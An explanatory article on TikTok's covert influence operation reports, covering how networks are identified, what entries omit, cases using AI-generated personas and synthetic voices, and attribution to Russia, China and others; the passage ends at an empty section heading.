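# TikTok's covert influence operation reports and AI-generated personas

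## What the reports contain and how a network gets into them

TikTok is a short-video app with a recommendation system, the For You feed, that supplies much of what each user watches. Like other large social networks, it attracts covert influence operations, in which people run groups of accounts, hide who they are, and try to sway public debate. Since May 2024, the company has published a dedicated report on the operations it finds and removes. Each entry describes one network, the set of accounts TikTok removed together, in a few sentences and a few numbers. Some entries mention AI, such as an AI-generated presenter or a synthetic voice, but many do not, and using AI is not the reason a network is listed.

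### The three tests

TikTok's policies define a covert influence operation by what the accounts do. They coordinate, they mislead people or TikTok's own systems, and they do so to influence public discussion of important social issues such as elections. Pegum (2024), in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, a company post from the weeks of Romania's presidential election, turned that definition into three kinds of evidence that investigators look for:

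- The accounts coordinate with each other. One entity may operate them, they may share devices, or they may work together to spread one narrative.
- They mislead users or TikTok's systems, for example by concealing their real location or by posing as people they are not.
- They try to manipulate public debate in order to change what a community believes or decides, for example around an election or a conflict.

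TikTok can remove a network whether or not its posts are false. Pegum explains that people who run influence operations often avoid posting anything that would break the rules by itself. For example, wanting Poland to leave the European Union is an ordinary political opinion, but TikTok removed 14 accounts that promoted it in 2025 because it judged them inauthentic and coordinated. The accounts also used AI-generated personas to deliver the message. People who openly campaign together for a cause don't break any rule, however similar their posts look.

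False and AI-made content falls under policies other than the one on covert influence operations. TikTok bans misleading AI videos that imitate a news organisation or show an invented crisis, and it removes them individually, whether or not they come from a network. The influence policy applies to an AI-generated persona only as a way of posing as someone else, just as it would to a stolen photograph used for the same purpose.

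The coordination test is loose on its own, since "working together to spread the same narrative" also describes most activism. Whether a network qualifies therefore depends largely on evidence of deception, and much of that evidence, such as device data and true locations, is visible only to TikTok.

### From signal to removal

An investigation begins with signals on the platform or with a tip. In its older reports, TikTok labeled a network "internal" if its own staff had found it unaided and "external" if an outside report had prompted the investigation. TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2022) for July to September 2022 lists five networks, all internal except a 14-account network in Kenya. Tips can come from authorities and from the threat intelligence firms that TikTok hires, and staff also search outside the app. Pegum recounts that in September 2024 TikTok broke up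 a network of 42 accounts that targeted German politics and whose operators coordinated on a separate messaging platform.

The investigators have backgrounds in threat intelligence, security, law enforcement and data science, and they look for links between accounts. TikTok reports to the EU every six months under a disinformation code. Its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025 describes these investigations as resource-intensive. TikTok removes an account when its teams have a "high degree of confidence" that the account is part of an operation or connects to a network they took down earlier.

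According to TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2024), which covers the last quarter of 2023, the company listed a network in the quarter in which it had completed the investigation, the removal and a post-mortem analysis. A network could therefore appear in a later quarter than the one in which TikTok removed its accounts.

Operators usually open new accounts after TikTok removes a network. TikTok calls these recidivist accounts and counts them separately. It counted 365 in the third quarter of 2022. Two years later, they far outnumbered the accounts in newly found networks, according to TikTok's *Bringing even more transparency to how we protect our platform* (2024). In October 2024, the company disrupted nine new operations with a total of 486 accounts and removed 26,946 accounts that belonged to old operations, about 55 times as many. In November, it disrupted three new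 operations with 154 accounts and removed 5,046 recidivist accounts.

So a month's count of new networks covers only a small part of the accounts that TikTok removes under this policy. A high number of returning accounts among the removals could mean that TikTok has become good at recognising networks it has removed before, or that those networks can return with almost no effort. The totals are consistent with both explanations because they leave out the returning accounts that went unnoticed.

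### The line between influence operations and spam

TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026. Antipov (2026) calculates in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (roughly, "A million banned bots a day, and no use") that this is about 960,000 a day. He adds that not all of them are bots, since people operate some fake accounts by hand. The total also varies a good deal, and was 147.7 million in the previous quarter, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026).

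Software does most of the removal on this scale. TikTok uses detection models and rule engines that block sign-ups matching known malicious patterns and delete registered accounts that behave oddly. Removing an influence network, by contrast, requires a team to investigate it and build a case. Pegum describes such networks as relatively rare and much better hidden, and warns that inauthentic behaviour which outsiders can spot is usually not part of one.

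The EU figures for the second half of 2025 show how far apart the two categories are. TikTok removed 26.3 million fake accounts in the EU in those six months. It listed six influence networks that had targeted or operated from Europe, with 560 accounts in all. The fake accounts had about three followers each on average, and the accounts in the networks about 1,800. (The comparison is rough, because TikTok assigns fake accounts to the country where they were last active, while a network's followers may live anywhere.)

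In July 2026 TikTok announced that it would also test improved systems to find accounts dedicated to posting AI-generated spam, which it said crowds out original creators. ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026) reprints the announcement. The tests cover politics, financial advice and medical content, according to Southern's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026). An invented AI commentator who talks constantly about elections to earn money may well be spam under TikTok's rules. TikTok would then count the account in a spam total of millions instead of listing it in an influence operation report, so the influence reports are a poor guide to how many AI-generated personas talk about politics on TikTok.

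A profit motive does not keep a network off TikTok's list. Pegum writes that people who exploit elections for profit do not count as influence operators unless they meet the three tests, and some evidently do. One network that TikTok listed in 2022 operated mainly from Spain, posed as American political parties, and sent users to fundraising and merchandise links, "likely" for financial gain. It had 104 accounts and 1.7 million followers, by far the largest following of the five. A Ukrainian network in the table for late 2023 also made money from traffic to outside sites. Neither entry includes TikTok's reasons for classing a partly commercial scheme as an influence operation.

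### From a quarterly table to monthly reports

TikTok first published the entries as one table in its quarterly enforcement report of December 2022. By the March 2024 edition, the table had grown to eleven networks. In May 2024, TikTok's *Strengthening our approach to countering influence attempts* (2024) announced a separate report to replace the table. TikTok said it had disrupted 15 operations and removed 3,001 associated accounts in the first four months of that year.

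TikTok began reporting regularly on networks' attempts to return, and it published more often. Social Media Today presented the case-by-case breakdown as new, but the quarterly tables already included one. A TikTok spokesperson told The Boston Globe (2024) that the company could now publish takedown reports closer to when it acted.

TikTok now calls the reports monthly. A September 2025 news post (TikTok, 2025) refers to "monthly disclosures", and its EU filing for the second half of 2025 refers to a "dedicated monthly report". "Monthly" refers more to the period each report covers than to when it is published. The reports for October and November 2024, for example, came out together on 18 December. TikTok counted over 50 disrupted operations in 2024.

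The most recent removals in the October 2026 press coverage were of two networks. TikTok gave details of them on 6 October, ahead of Israel's election, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026). In June, TikTok removed a network of five accounts that it assessed as operating from Iran and that used fictitious identities to reach Israelis and Americans. In July, it removed a network of 306 accounts that operated from Israel.

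A separate company, TikTok USDS, took over the app's US operations in January 2026 and publishes its own enforcement reports. The first came out in July, and the second, covering April to June, followed in the autumn. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the second report's main figures, which are 14.6 million fake accounts removed and another 64.8 million spam accounts blocked before they were created. These figures cover spam and fake engagement and don't show whether the US company will also list influence networks individually.

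### What an entry contains, and what it leaves out

The EU filings reproduce entries for networks with a European connection. This is one from the second half of 2025, taken apart:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Operating location | Belarus | Where TikTok assesses that the network operated, which is not the same as who ran it |
| Accounts | 15 removed | Accounts in the network that TikTok took down |
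| Followers | 50,498 | Accounts that followed any account in the network on the day of removal |
| Audience | European | TikTok's assessment of the people the network targeted |
| Narrative | Criticism of Polish and Latvian immigration policies | What the accounts set out to amplify |
| Tactics | Some accounts posed as local media and independent journalism outlets | How the network tried to gain credibility |
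| Views after action | "Not measured" | No figure |
| Engagement after action | "Not measured" | No figure |

The quarterly tables also showed whether TikTok found each network itself or through an outside source, which these EU entries do not. Neither gives account names, sample posts, the date the network started, or the number of people who watched its videos before TikTok acted. A reader can learn that 15 accounts used false identities to criticise Polish immigration policy, but cannot see any of their posts.

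Antipov's main complaint is that the reports leave out how many people saw a network's material, how far its posts travelled and how long it ran unnoticed. Without this information, he argues, the number of removed accounts mostly measures the moderators' workload. His best example is a network in Kazakhstan. By his account of TikTok's report, it had only six accounts but nearly 493,000 followers, because the operators took pages that were already popular and used them to post criticism of US foreign policy. It had the fewest accounts of the three networks compared here but about 82,000 followers per account, against about 40 for the Israeli network removed in July 2026 and about 79 for a Russian network of 1,686 accounts from 2022.

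Follower counts measure a network's audience only slightly better than account counts do. Some people who followed a page in Kazakhstan before it turned political may have scrolled past the new material, since they had followed the page for something else. Follower counts can also understate the audience, because the For You feed shows videos to people who follow none of the accounts involved. A network with few followers may have had a large audience that its entry doesn't show.

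TikTok does report view counts in another part of the same EU filing. It removed 170,680 videos in the EU in the second half of 2025 for breaking its rules on edited and AI-generated media, and it reports that those videos had drawn 513 million views. The company can therefore measure the audience of removed material, at least for single videos. A technical obstacle is unlikely to explain the missing figures for networks, though TikTok may have other reasons for leaving them out.

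Outside researchers sometimes supply details that the entries lack. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) examined a set of protest videos using publicly available TikTok data. The videos had from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of views, and the accounts had from six to tens of thousands of followers. But outsiders cannot see shared devices or hidden locations, so they must infer coordination from public data. TikTok has the device and location evidence but does not publish account names, so there is no direct way to match the accounts in an investigation like DFRLab's to an entry in TikTok's reports.

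## Networks that TikTok says used AI-generated faces, voices and videos

TikTok's EU filings for 2025 list 22 influence networks that targeted or operated from Europe. Sixteen are in its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for January to June, and six are in its report for July to December. TikTok mentions AI in three of the 22 entries. The followers per account in this table are calculated from TikTok's figures.

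| Operating location | Ukraine | Thailand | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 2025 | First | Second | Second |
| Accounts removed | 28,713 | 398 | 14 |
| Followers | 300,456 | 709,570 | 35,929 |
| Followers per account | 10 | 1,783 | 2,566 |
| Audience | Russia, Georgia, Croatia and Belarus | Chinese speakers | Poland |
| Message | Opposition to candidates with Russian-aligned agendas, support for anti-government protests, ethnic hatred | Chinese dominance and Western inefficiency | Poland should leave the EU |
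| Stated AI use | Profile pictures of people who do not exist | Commentary on world events, often with animal characters | Invented people who delivered the message |

The Ukrainian network used AI for its profile pictures. TikTok assessed that the operators had made them with "off-platform" generative tools, which rules out TikTok's own AI effects. It does not mention AI in connection with the network's videos or comments. TikTok does not discuss the operators' motives either, but they likely used AI because they needed many faces for nearly 29,000 accounts and a reverse image search can't trace a generated face to an original, as it can with a stolen photograph.

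The Thai network used AI to make the content itself. Few viewers would mistake an animal character for a real person, so the deception was about who ran the accounts. TikTok does not explain why a network aimed at Chinese speakers is on a European list. Its criteria for the list imply that the network targeted at least one European market, presumably through Chinese speakers who live there.

The Polish case is the only one in which TikTok says AI-generated people delivered the message. It also has the most outside evidence, because journalists and officials saw videos of this kind while they were still online.

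### The Polish videos and the dispute over their origin

In December 2025, a TikTok account named "Prawilne_Polki" (roughly, "Proper Polish Girls") posted AI-generated videos in which young women called for Polexit, Poland's departure from the EU. Outsiders cannot confirm that the account belonged to the 14-account network, but it matches the network in country, message, period and use of AI personas.

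According to Notes from Poland's *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (2025), the women wore national symbols and addressed young Poles. Some videos attacked Donald Tusk's pro-EU government instead of calling for Polexit. The profile also carried a slogan associated with Grzegorz Braun, a radical-right politician who wants Poland to leave the EU. In Euronews, Galka Reczko (2025) described the women as attractive and well-spoken. According to Polskie Radio, each video that the fact-checking service Konkret24 examined showed a different woman. The account therefore did not depend on viewers getting to know one invented person. Polskie Radio put the target age at 15 to 25 and the views in the hundreds of thousands.

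Konkret24 found that the account had existed since May 2023 and had first posted unrelated entertainment in English, probably under a different owner. It took its Polish name only on 13 December 2025. Radio Kraków's *Patriotyzm z algorytmu* ("Patriotism from the algorithm") uses the term "zombie accounts" for profiles with this kind of history. The account was gone by 30 December, after many users had complained about it.

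On 29 December, Standerski (2025), a deputy digital affairs minister, asked the European Commission in *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform* to investigate TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms manage risks and moderate content. He also asked it to consider interim measures and to make TikTok report on the material's scale and reach. He wrote that the videos had the "characteristics of a coordinated disinformation campaign" but did not mention Russia. heise online's *AI disinformation on TikTok*, citing a Politico newsletter, reported that the Commission had begun to examine TikTok's compliance.

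The Polish government's spokesman, Adam Szłapka, went further, saying there was "no doubt" that this was Russian disinformation and noting that some of the spoken texts contained Russian syntax. According to Reuters, Poland's position was that this was "almost certainly" Russian disinformation. In the filing published in March 2026, TikTok says the network operated from Poland and does not mention a Russian connection.

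Both accounts could be true, since people in Poland may have worked for a Russian client. But TikTok's assessment counts against the simplest version of the Russian theory, in which a team in Russia ran the accounts. Elsewhere in the 2025 filings, TikTok named Russia in an entry on a network that had used location-hiding services, and it listed one network's location as "unidentified", but it did neither in this case.

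The syntax is weaker evidence. It may reflect a Russian-speaking scriptwriter, who could live anywhere, or poor machine translation. The public evidence suggests that the network operated from Poland, but its backers, if any, are unknown.

### Synthetic voices in 2022 and 2023

TikTok's first table of influence networks, from December 2022, included one that used synthetic speech. TikTok assessed that the network, which had 1,686 accounts and 133,564 followers, operated from Russia and mainly targeted Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Its operators posed as locals and used speech synthesis in German, Italian and English to promote a pro-Russian view of the war in Ukraine. Speech synthesis lets a small team narrate videos in languages none of its members speak, without a foreign accent that would reveal them.

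In February 2023, Meduza's *TikTok discovered and blocked a web of Russian propaganda accounts* reported a network of 1,682 accounts, four fewer than in TikTok's table. The two descriptions give the same location, target countries and languages, so they almost certainly refer to the same network.

A much larger Russian operation followed in the summer of 2023. It targeted Oleksii Reznikov, then Ukraine's defence minister, with false claims that he and his daughter had bought luxury villas and cars. DFRLab's *Massive Russian influence operation targeted former Ukrainian defense minister on TikTok* presents a joint investigation with BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team. DFRLab noticed the videos in late July, when users on X were reposting them. Each account behind them had uploaded one video, with AI-generated narration. BBC Verify then found hundreds more accounts that behaved the same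 way, and the campaign covered at least seven languages.

The videos were simple. The earliest one DFRLab describes, from 7 July, combined a still image of Reznikov and one of a villa in Madrid with text and a synthetic voice. A second video that day used a similar script but a different villa and price. DFRLab traced the pictures to property listings and architecture websites, and found that a villa in Cannes that Reznikov's daughter had supposedly bought was still for sale. The profile pictures were not AI-generated, as far as DFRLab could trace them. One showed the actor Chris Evans, and another was a stock photograph.

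Some of the videos still reached a large audience. The one about the Cannes villa had 1.7 million views on TikTok, and a copy on X had another 2.3 million. A real scandal over the ministry's food purchases probably helped them spread, as DFRLab points out, although investigators had not directly implicated Reznikov in it. President Zelenskyy asked for Reznikov's resignation on 3 September, but the timing doesn't show that the videos contributed to his removal.

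TikTok told the researchers that this was the largest influence operation it had ever uncovered. It called the operation very sophisticated and was confident that it was based in Russia. By the time DFRLab published its findings on 14 December 2023, TikTok had removed more than 12,800 accounts with over 847,000 followers.

TikTok's own entry, published a day earlier, lists a Russian network of 12,820 accounts with 847,760 followers that promoted "pro-Russian foreign policy viewpoints" to Europeans, including people in Germany and Ukraine. Judging by the figures, this is almost certainly the Reznikov network, but the entry does not mention Reznikov, corruption claims or AI.

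### Why a missing mention of AI proves little

TikTok's Reznikov entry doesn't mention AI, even though synthetic narration was among the features that led outsiders to the network. TikTok may have considered the narration unimportant, since its case rested on how the accounts behaved. A reader who searched the entries for "AI" would miss this network, the largest operation TikTok had found up to then.

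Several of the 2025 entries also describe personas without explaining how the operators made them. A Romanian network of 60 accounts used "fictitious personas" to comment on elections, an Iranian one used "inauthentic personas", and a Chinese one built its audience with personas that gave financial advice. The operators may have generated the faces, stolen them or used no faces at all. Three is therefore the minimum number of European networks that used AI in 2025, and the true number could be much higher. An earlier entry, on a Kenyan network from 2022, contains the phrase "manipulated media", which covers ordinary video editing as well as AI.

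Where TikTok does mention AI, it does so only in a phrase. It names no tool, shows no example and doesn't explain how its investigators recognised the material as AI-generated, so outsiders have to take its word that the avatars were generated. The investigators may have relied on hidden data in the files, on detection software or on their own eyes. For ordinary posts, TikTok can apply an AI label automatically when a user has worked with its own AI effects or when a file carries Content Credentials, metadata that records how the file was made. The word "off-platform" in the Ukrainian entry rules out TikTok's own effects as the source.

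No 2026 entry that mentions AI seems to have attracted press coverage. TikTok described the Iranian network it removed in June 2026 as using fictitious identities, which is as ambiguous as its 2025 wording. Outside researchers found AI in campaigns on TikTok in both April and November, which suggests that operators had not given up on it. DFRLab found it in at least 25 accounts aimed at Moldova, and *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) identified it in 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts aimed at Canadians.

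### Accounts and followers in the 2025 lists

Adding up the 22 European entries for 2025 gives a result that is easy to misread.

| Networks | Accounts | Followers | Followers per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with stated AI use | 29,125 | 1,045,955 | 36 |
| 19 others | 2,705 | 10,362,107 | 3,831 |
| All 22 | 31,830 | 11,408,062 | 358 |

The three networks that TikTok says used AI had about 92% of the removed accounts but only about 9% of the followers. Each percentage depends heavily on a single network, so the figures don't show that AI now runs most influence accounts or that AI accounts fail to attract followers.

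The Ukrainian network had 90% of all the accounts. Without it, the networks that TikTok says used AI would have 13% of the accounts and 7% of the followers. A network in Togo with no stated AI use had 129 accounts and 6.6 million followers, or 58% of the total. It criticised French policy in West Africa in a news-like format. If TikTok had listed this network in a different year, the AI networks' share of followers would have been about 22% instead of 9%.

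Comparing followers per account keeps one large network from dominating the results. The Ukrainian network had about 10 followers per account, the Thai one about 1,800 and the Polish one about 2,600. The median among the 19 other networks was about 920, so the Thai and Polish networks had more than most. The 19 ranged from 38, for a Russian network that posed as European journalists, to about 51,000, for the one in Togo, so the Ukrainian network had the fewest of all.

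These figures cannot establish whether AI made a network more persuasive, because people can follow an account without changing their minds. If "Prawilne_Polki" was part of the Polish network, some of that network's 35,929 followers may have followed it for English-language entertainment. The accounts may also have served different purposes. Thousands of accounts with AI-generated avatars could make an opinion look popular by commenting on other people's videos, which requires no followers. TikTok does not say whether the Ukrainian accounts were used this way.

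The Reznikov network's follower count understates its audience. The network had about 66 followers per account, which would put it near the bottom of the 2025 list, but its Cannes video alone had about twice as many views as the entire network had followers.

A fair test of AI's effect would compare similar networks with and without it. The closest pair in the filings is the Thai network and a Chinese one from the first half of the year, which also praised China to Chinese speakers and for which TikTok mentions no AI. The Thai network had about 1,800 followers per account and the Chinese one about 1,400. That gap is small compared with the differences among the other networks, and the Chinese network had attracted some of its followers with financial advice. It may also have used AI without TikTok mentioning it. Determining AI's effect would require view counts for individual posts and some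 measure of what viewers believed afterwards.

The sample also includes only networks with a European connection. These are probably a minority of the 2025 total, since TikTok (2025) reported over 50 networks worldwide in 2024. Operators who target Asia, Africa or the Americas may use AI more or less often.

### Removals of individual AI videos

TikTok's figures for AI content that broke its rules are much larger, but they count individual videos, most of which may have no connection to an influence network. TikTok removed 170,680 videos in the EU in the second half of 2025, about seven times the 24,213 it removed in the first half. In Poland, removals rose from 655 to 7,227. The totals also include media edited without AI, because one policy covers both.

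TikTok reports that it improved its automated detection, trained its moderators to recognise deceptive AI content and widened the policy in the second half of the year, so the rise does not show that deceptive AI videos became seven times as common. More AI material was probably circulating too. The number of videos in the EU that TikTok itself labelled as AI-generated rose from 5.4 million to 22.3 million, although better detection would also push that figure up. The removed videos averaged about 8,800 views in the first half and about 3,000 in the second. The drop could mean that TikTok caught them earlier or that it caught more videos that few people would have watched anyway.

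TikTok's AI-content policy does not obviously ban a video of an invented adult calling for Polexit. Apart from fake news reports and invented crises, its bans mainly cover real people, such as a public figure shown taking a political position. TikTok requires users to disclose realistic AI-generated people, so an unlabelled video would break that rule. Even if the network labelled its videos, TikTok could remove it as an influence operation.

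## How TikTok attributes networks, and what it says about Russia and China

In nearly every entry in its reports, TikTok assesses that a network "operated from" one country and "targeted" a certain audience. In the notes to its table for late 2023, TikTok defines "operated from" as the geographic location of the operation and warns that it "may not be able to attribute networks to specific entities, individuals, or groups". The phrase is therefore not, by itself, an accusation against the country's government.

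### What "operated from" means

TikTok infers a network's location from "technical and behavioral evidence" in its own data and in open sources. In its EU filings, it applies the same standard to the target audience. TikTok doesn't list the evidence. The technical part probably includes IP addresses, which show roughly where an internet connection comes from, and the settings of the phones that logged in. The behavioural part could include the hours when accounts post. Some networks have two locations. The table for late 2023 includes one that operated from Venezuela and Panama and another from Russia and Germany.

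Location is one of four things a reader might want to know about a network, and each requires different evidence. The last column shows how often TikTok provides each one in its 22 European entries for 2025.

| Claim | Evidence it would take | In the 22 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Where the operators sit | Connection and device data, working hours | A country in 21 |
| Who they are | Identity records, or technical links to a known organisation | None |
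| Who pays them | Contracts, payments or leaked messages | None |
| Whose interests the posts serve | The posts themselves | A political aim in all 22, though TikTok describes two only as promoting "certain narratives" |

The fourth claim is the easiest to confuse with the second and third. Two of the Hungarian networks promoted Fidesz and two of the German ones promoted the AfD, but TikTok does not claim that either party ran or paid for them. Supporters may have run the networks without either party's knowledge.

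At least 12 of these 22 networks operated from the country they mainly targeted. The Boston Globe's *TikTok says it removed an influence campaign originating in China* (2024) noted the same pattern in the first four months of 2024 and said TikTok had not attributed any of those networks to a specific government or private actor.

### When operators hide their location

People who connect through a VPN, a service that relays internet traffic through its own servers, appear to be wherever the server is. In one of the 2025 entries, the operators hid their location well enough that TikTok listed it as "Unidentified" and credited the network with "advanced operational security". The network had nine accounts and 4,164 followers, and it promoted Portugal's Socialist Party and attacked the rival Social Democratic Party during the 2025 election. The operators may have been Portuguese activists or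 people on another continent.

TikTok attributed one network to China and another to Russia in the first half of 2025, although it reports that both also disguised their locations. It doesn't explain how it identified the countries. A single login without the VPN might be enough, and networks of 2,029 and 116 accounts have more opportunities for such a mistake than a network of nine.

If operators made a network convincingly appear to be run from the wrong country, TikTok would list that country instead of "Unidentified". TikTok's published standard of a "high degree of confidence" applies to whether an account belongs to an influence operation, and the entries give no confidence level for the location.

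### Networks that operated from China

In February 2024, TikTok removed 16 accounts, with 110,000 followers, that it assessed as operating from China and targeting Americans. The Boston Globe called this the second-largest network TikTok had detected from China, after one with 141,000 followers in the second quarter of 2023. The accounts promoted Chinese culture and the government's policy decisions and strategic objectives, according to TikTok's entry, quoted in *TikTok Manipulation Report Is Too Little Too Late* (Uren, 2024). They impersonated well-known American creators and celebrities to build an audience.

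The network that TikTok reported in 2025 had 2,029 accounts and 2,844,039 followers, about 26 times as many as the 2024 network had. It targeted Chinese speakers around the world and promoted the idea that China is economically, politically and technologically superior. Its operators invented people who advertised financial advice, again to build an audience.

Neither entry attributes the network to the Chinese state. The 2024 posts supported government policy, which makes state involvement plausible, but a contractor, a patriotic group or a business hoping for official favour could have posted the same things.

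### Networks that promoted China or Russia from elsewhere

Much of the pro-China activity TikTok has found came from networks that operated outside China. Of the 22 European entries for 2025, three describe networks that promoted China, but only one entry lists China as its location. The other two networks operated from Thailand and the United States. In late 2023, TikTok also listed a network that operated from Taiwan, used fake news accounts and promoted pro-China views of cross-strait relations to Taiwanese users.

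The American case shows most clearly that a network can operate in one country and benefit another. TikTok removed ten accounts with about 57,000 followers in the second half of 2025. The operators had created fake media brands that promoted Russia and China as world leaders. They targeted Latino Americans, African Americans and people in Africa, as well as English and Spanish speakers worldwide. Russia and China both stood to gain, but TikTok does not report that either was involved. The operators might have been paid agents or Americans who believed what they posted. Because the accounts promoted both countries, their content doesn't point to a single likely sponsor.

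A network that spreads pro-Russian content isn't necessarily run from Russia. The late 2023 table includes a network that operated from Iraq and spread pro-Russian views of the war in Ukraine to Iraqis. A German network in the same table promoted the AfD and repeated talking points from Russian state-affiliated media without disclosing their source. These talking points show where the network got its material, but not who ran its accounts.

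### The fake journalists and Operation Matryoshka

TikTok's Russian entry for the first half of 2025 covers 116 accounts with 4,372 followers. The accounts posed as journalists from established European news agencies and attacked Moldova's government and the country's EU candidacy. TikTok assessed that the network operated from Russia.

Euronews described very similar activity in June 2025. Accounts on TikTok and X posed as current or former Euronews journalists, and one claimed to be its former chief executive. They shared fake Euronews-branded videos. One video claimed that Moldova had more carriers of sexually transmitted diseases than any other European country, and others described waves of illegal migration from Moldova to Italy. The videos had thousands of views and likes.

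Fake reports attributed to real news organisations are also typical of Operation Matryoshka, a pro-Russian disinformation campaign. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found 50 TikTok accounts that repeated one of the campaign's claims in June 2025. The claim was that the BBC had reported that thousands of absentee ballots in Moldova's 2024 elections came from dead people. The posts received more than 50,000 views.

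TikTok told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre on 21 July 2025 that it had already removed more than 110 accounts in a network whose behaviour was "similar in description" to that of Matryoshka's accounts. It promised details in its report for June.

The 116 accounts may well be the same network, since the number, the period and the target's location all seem to fit, but no source says so, and TikTok does not call its own network Matryoshka. Outside researchers have been more direct about naming Matryoshka. In *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*, Biro found over 100 TikTok accounts, dozens of which posted almost nothing but AI-generated videos, and presents them as an example of how the Kremlin's Matryoshka network works. Some of the videos aimed to persuade viewers that the EU was attacking the Orthodox religion. A link to Matryoshka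 would not show that these accounts belonged to the network TikTok removed, since one campaign can use several networks.

### When TikTok named RT's and Sputnik's owners

On 23 September 2024, TikTok announced that it had removed accounts associated with two Russian state media organisations for engaging in covert influence operations. *TikTok removes Russian state media accounts for 'covert influence operations'* (Hadero, 2024) identifies them as TV-Novosti, the parent of the broadcaster RT, and Rossiya Segodnya, which runs the news agencies RIA Novosti and Sputnik. RT said TikTok had removed nearly 40 accounts, according to The Record's *TikTok blocks dozens of Kremlin-backed media accounts*.

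TikTok had already labelled such accounts as state-controlled media and kept their videos out of the For You feed, and according to Social Media Today it had limited access to them in the EU and the UK. The charge of covert activity is puzzling, because anyone who saw a label knew that a government controlled the account. The organisations may also have run accounts that did not disclose the connection. According to Tech.co's *TikTok Follows Facebook and Bans 'Deceptive' Russian Media Accounts*, TikTok deferred the details to its report for September.

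TikTok could name these organisations partly because they were already publicly known. In a normal investigation, staff start with anonymous accounts and try to identify the people behind them. Meta had banned RT and Sputnik a week earlier, and the US Justice Department had published evidence of Russian efforts to influence the American election. MediaPost's *TikTok Bans Russian State Media Ahead Of U.S. Presidential Election* reports that TikTok removed three more accounts, which represented a media company, its founder and a faked news outlet. TikTok cited deceptive behaviour and paid political promotion.

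TikTok later used the connection to identify returning accounts. In November 2024, it removed 11 accounts aimed at Romanians and Moldovans that it "believed to be associated with Sputnik Media". This is a looser claim than saying that Sputnik ran them, but it shows that TikTok will go beyond "operated from" and name an organisation when it thinks it has the evidence.

### A Romanian network with an unknown client

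Romania cited online manipulation as a reason for cancelling its presidential election in December 2024, according to Universul's *TikTok reports massive cheating in Romanian elections*. TikTok's account of what happened on its service changed several times within weeks. In an early statement, the company said it had found no proof of foreign influence and no evidence for a claim about 5,000 fake accounts, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*.

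TikTok (2024) published the later updates on a single page:

- On 6 December, it described the networks aimed at the election as small and domestic. The only one it had found that focused on Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, had 78 accounts.
- On 17 December, it reported 4,453 accounts that "operated from Turkey" and promoted AUR, a Romanian political party, and to a smaller extent Georgescu.
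- On 7 January 2025, it announced that it had banned another 22,764 accounts from the same network, which brought the total to 27,217. The accounts posted comments instead of videos and had about three followers each. TikTok's review indicated that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments.

TikTok added that it did not know who had directed the activity or where they were. The passage VSquare quotes from TikTok's report describes the network as working through a fake engagement provider and does not mention Turkey. The location TikTok first gave may have been that of the provider or its equipment, though TikTok has not confirmed this. A reader who saw only the December update could have concluded that someone in Turkey wanted to influence Romania's election.

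The usual methods are less useful for identifying the client of a seller like this. Shared devices can link thousands of accounts to one another and to the seller, but the client never has to log in to any of them. Payment records might identify the client if they exist and carry a real name, but the seller or a bank would normally hold them.

The messages also don't show who placed the order. AUR and Georgescu stood to benefit, but it could have come from a party official, a private donor or a foreign government.

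### Can a Chinese-owned company report on Chinese operations?

When TikTok launched its separate report in May 2024, a US law required its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned. The Boston Globe observed that TikTok was publicising its removals while fighting to stay in the United States.

Uren found the report useful for what it revealed about the campaigns, but argued that it would do nothing to calm fears about Chinese influence. He worried less about Chinese operators fooling TikTok's algorithm than about the Chinese government controlling it, since the Communist Party can put pressure on the company's owners in China. The Center for Internet Security's *TikTok* raises a similar concern, that the platform could nudge American users towards positions that favour the party.

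The objection holds up because the reports cover groups of deceptive accounts. A company could quietly recommend more pro-China videos, or fewer critical ones, without using fake accounts, and the reports would not list it. The absence of such cases from the reports is therefore no evidence that they don't exist. But the objection describes only a possibility, and the Globe noted in May 2024 that no such campaign had been reported.

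TikTok's published entries include Chinese networks, which is evidence against a blanket policy of protecting Chinese operators by leaving them out. One of these, the 2,029-account network, was especially conspicuous because it had about a quarter of all followers in the European lists for 2025. TikTok could still be publishing some Chinese networks and withholding others.

TikTok named two Russian organisations in 2024, but no organisation in its entries on the Chinese networks of 2024 and 2025. Meta went further in 2023, when it linked a network that was also active on TikTok to Chinese law enforcement, according to TIME's *Meta Takes Down 'Largest Ever' Chinese Influence Operation*. TikTok may have been cautious about China, or it may have had less evidence about who ran the networks it found.

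The change in control of TikTok's US business in January 2026 addresses part of the ownership objection, because a separate company now runs the app there. The objection still applies to the removals of 2023 to 2025, which predate the change, and the change does not by itself address the concern for users outside the United States.

To test for under-reporting, researchers would need a Chinese network that outsiders had found on TikTok independently. One candidate is a network that the research company Graphika described in 2024, whose accounts posed as Americans frustrated with their country's politics. Michigan Public (2024) reports that it attracted little attention from real users, apart from one TikTok video. If TikTok published account names, researchers could check whether it had removed these accounts. They would need different data to test the recommendation system for bias, such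 as records of which videos TikTok promoted and to whom.

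## How the reports compare with those of Meta and OpenAI

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also publish threat reports on the influence operations they disrupt. Meta has much the same kinds of evidence as TikTok but publishes more of it, which suggests that TikTok chose to leave several of the gaps in its entries. OpenAI has different evidence, which lets it document operators' use of AI in ways that TikTok and Meta cannot.

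### What each company can see

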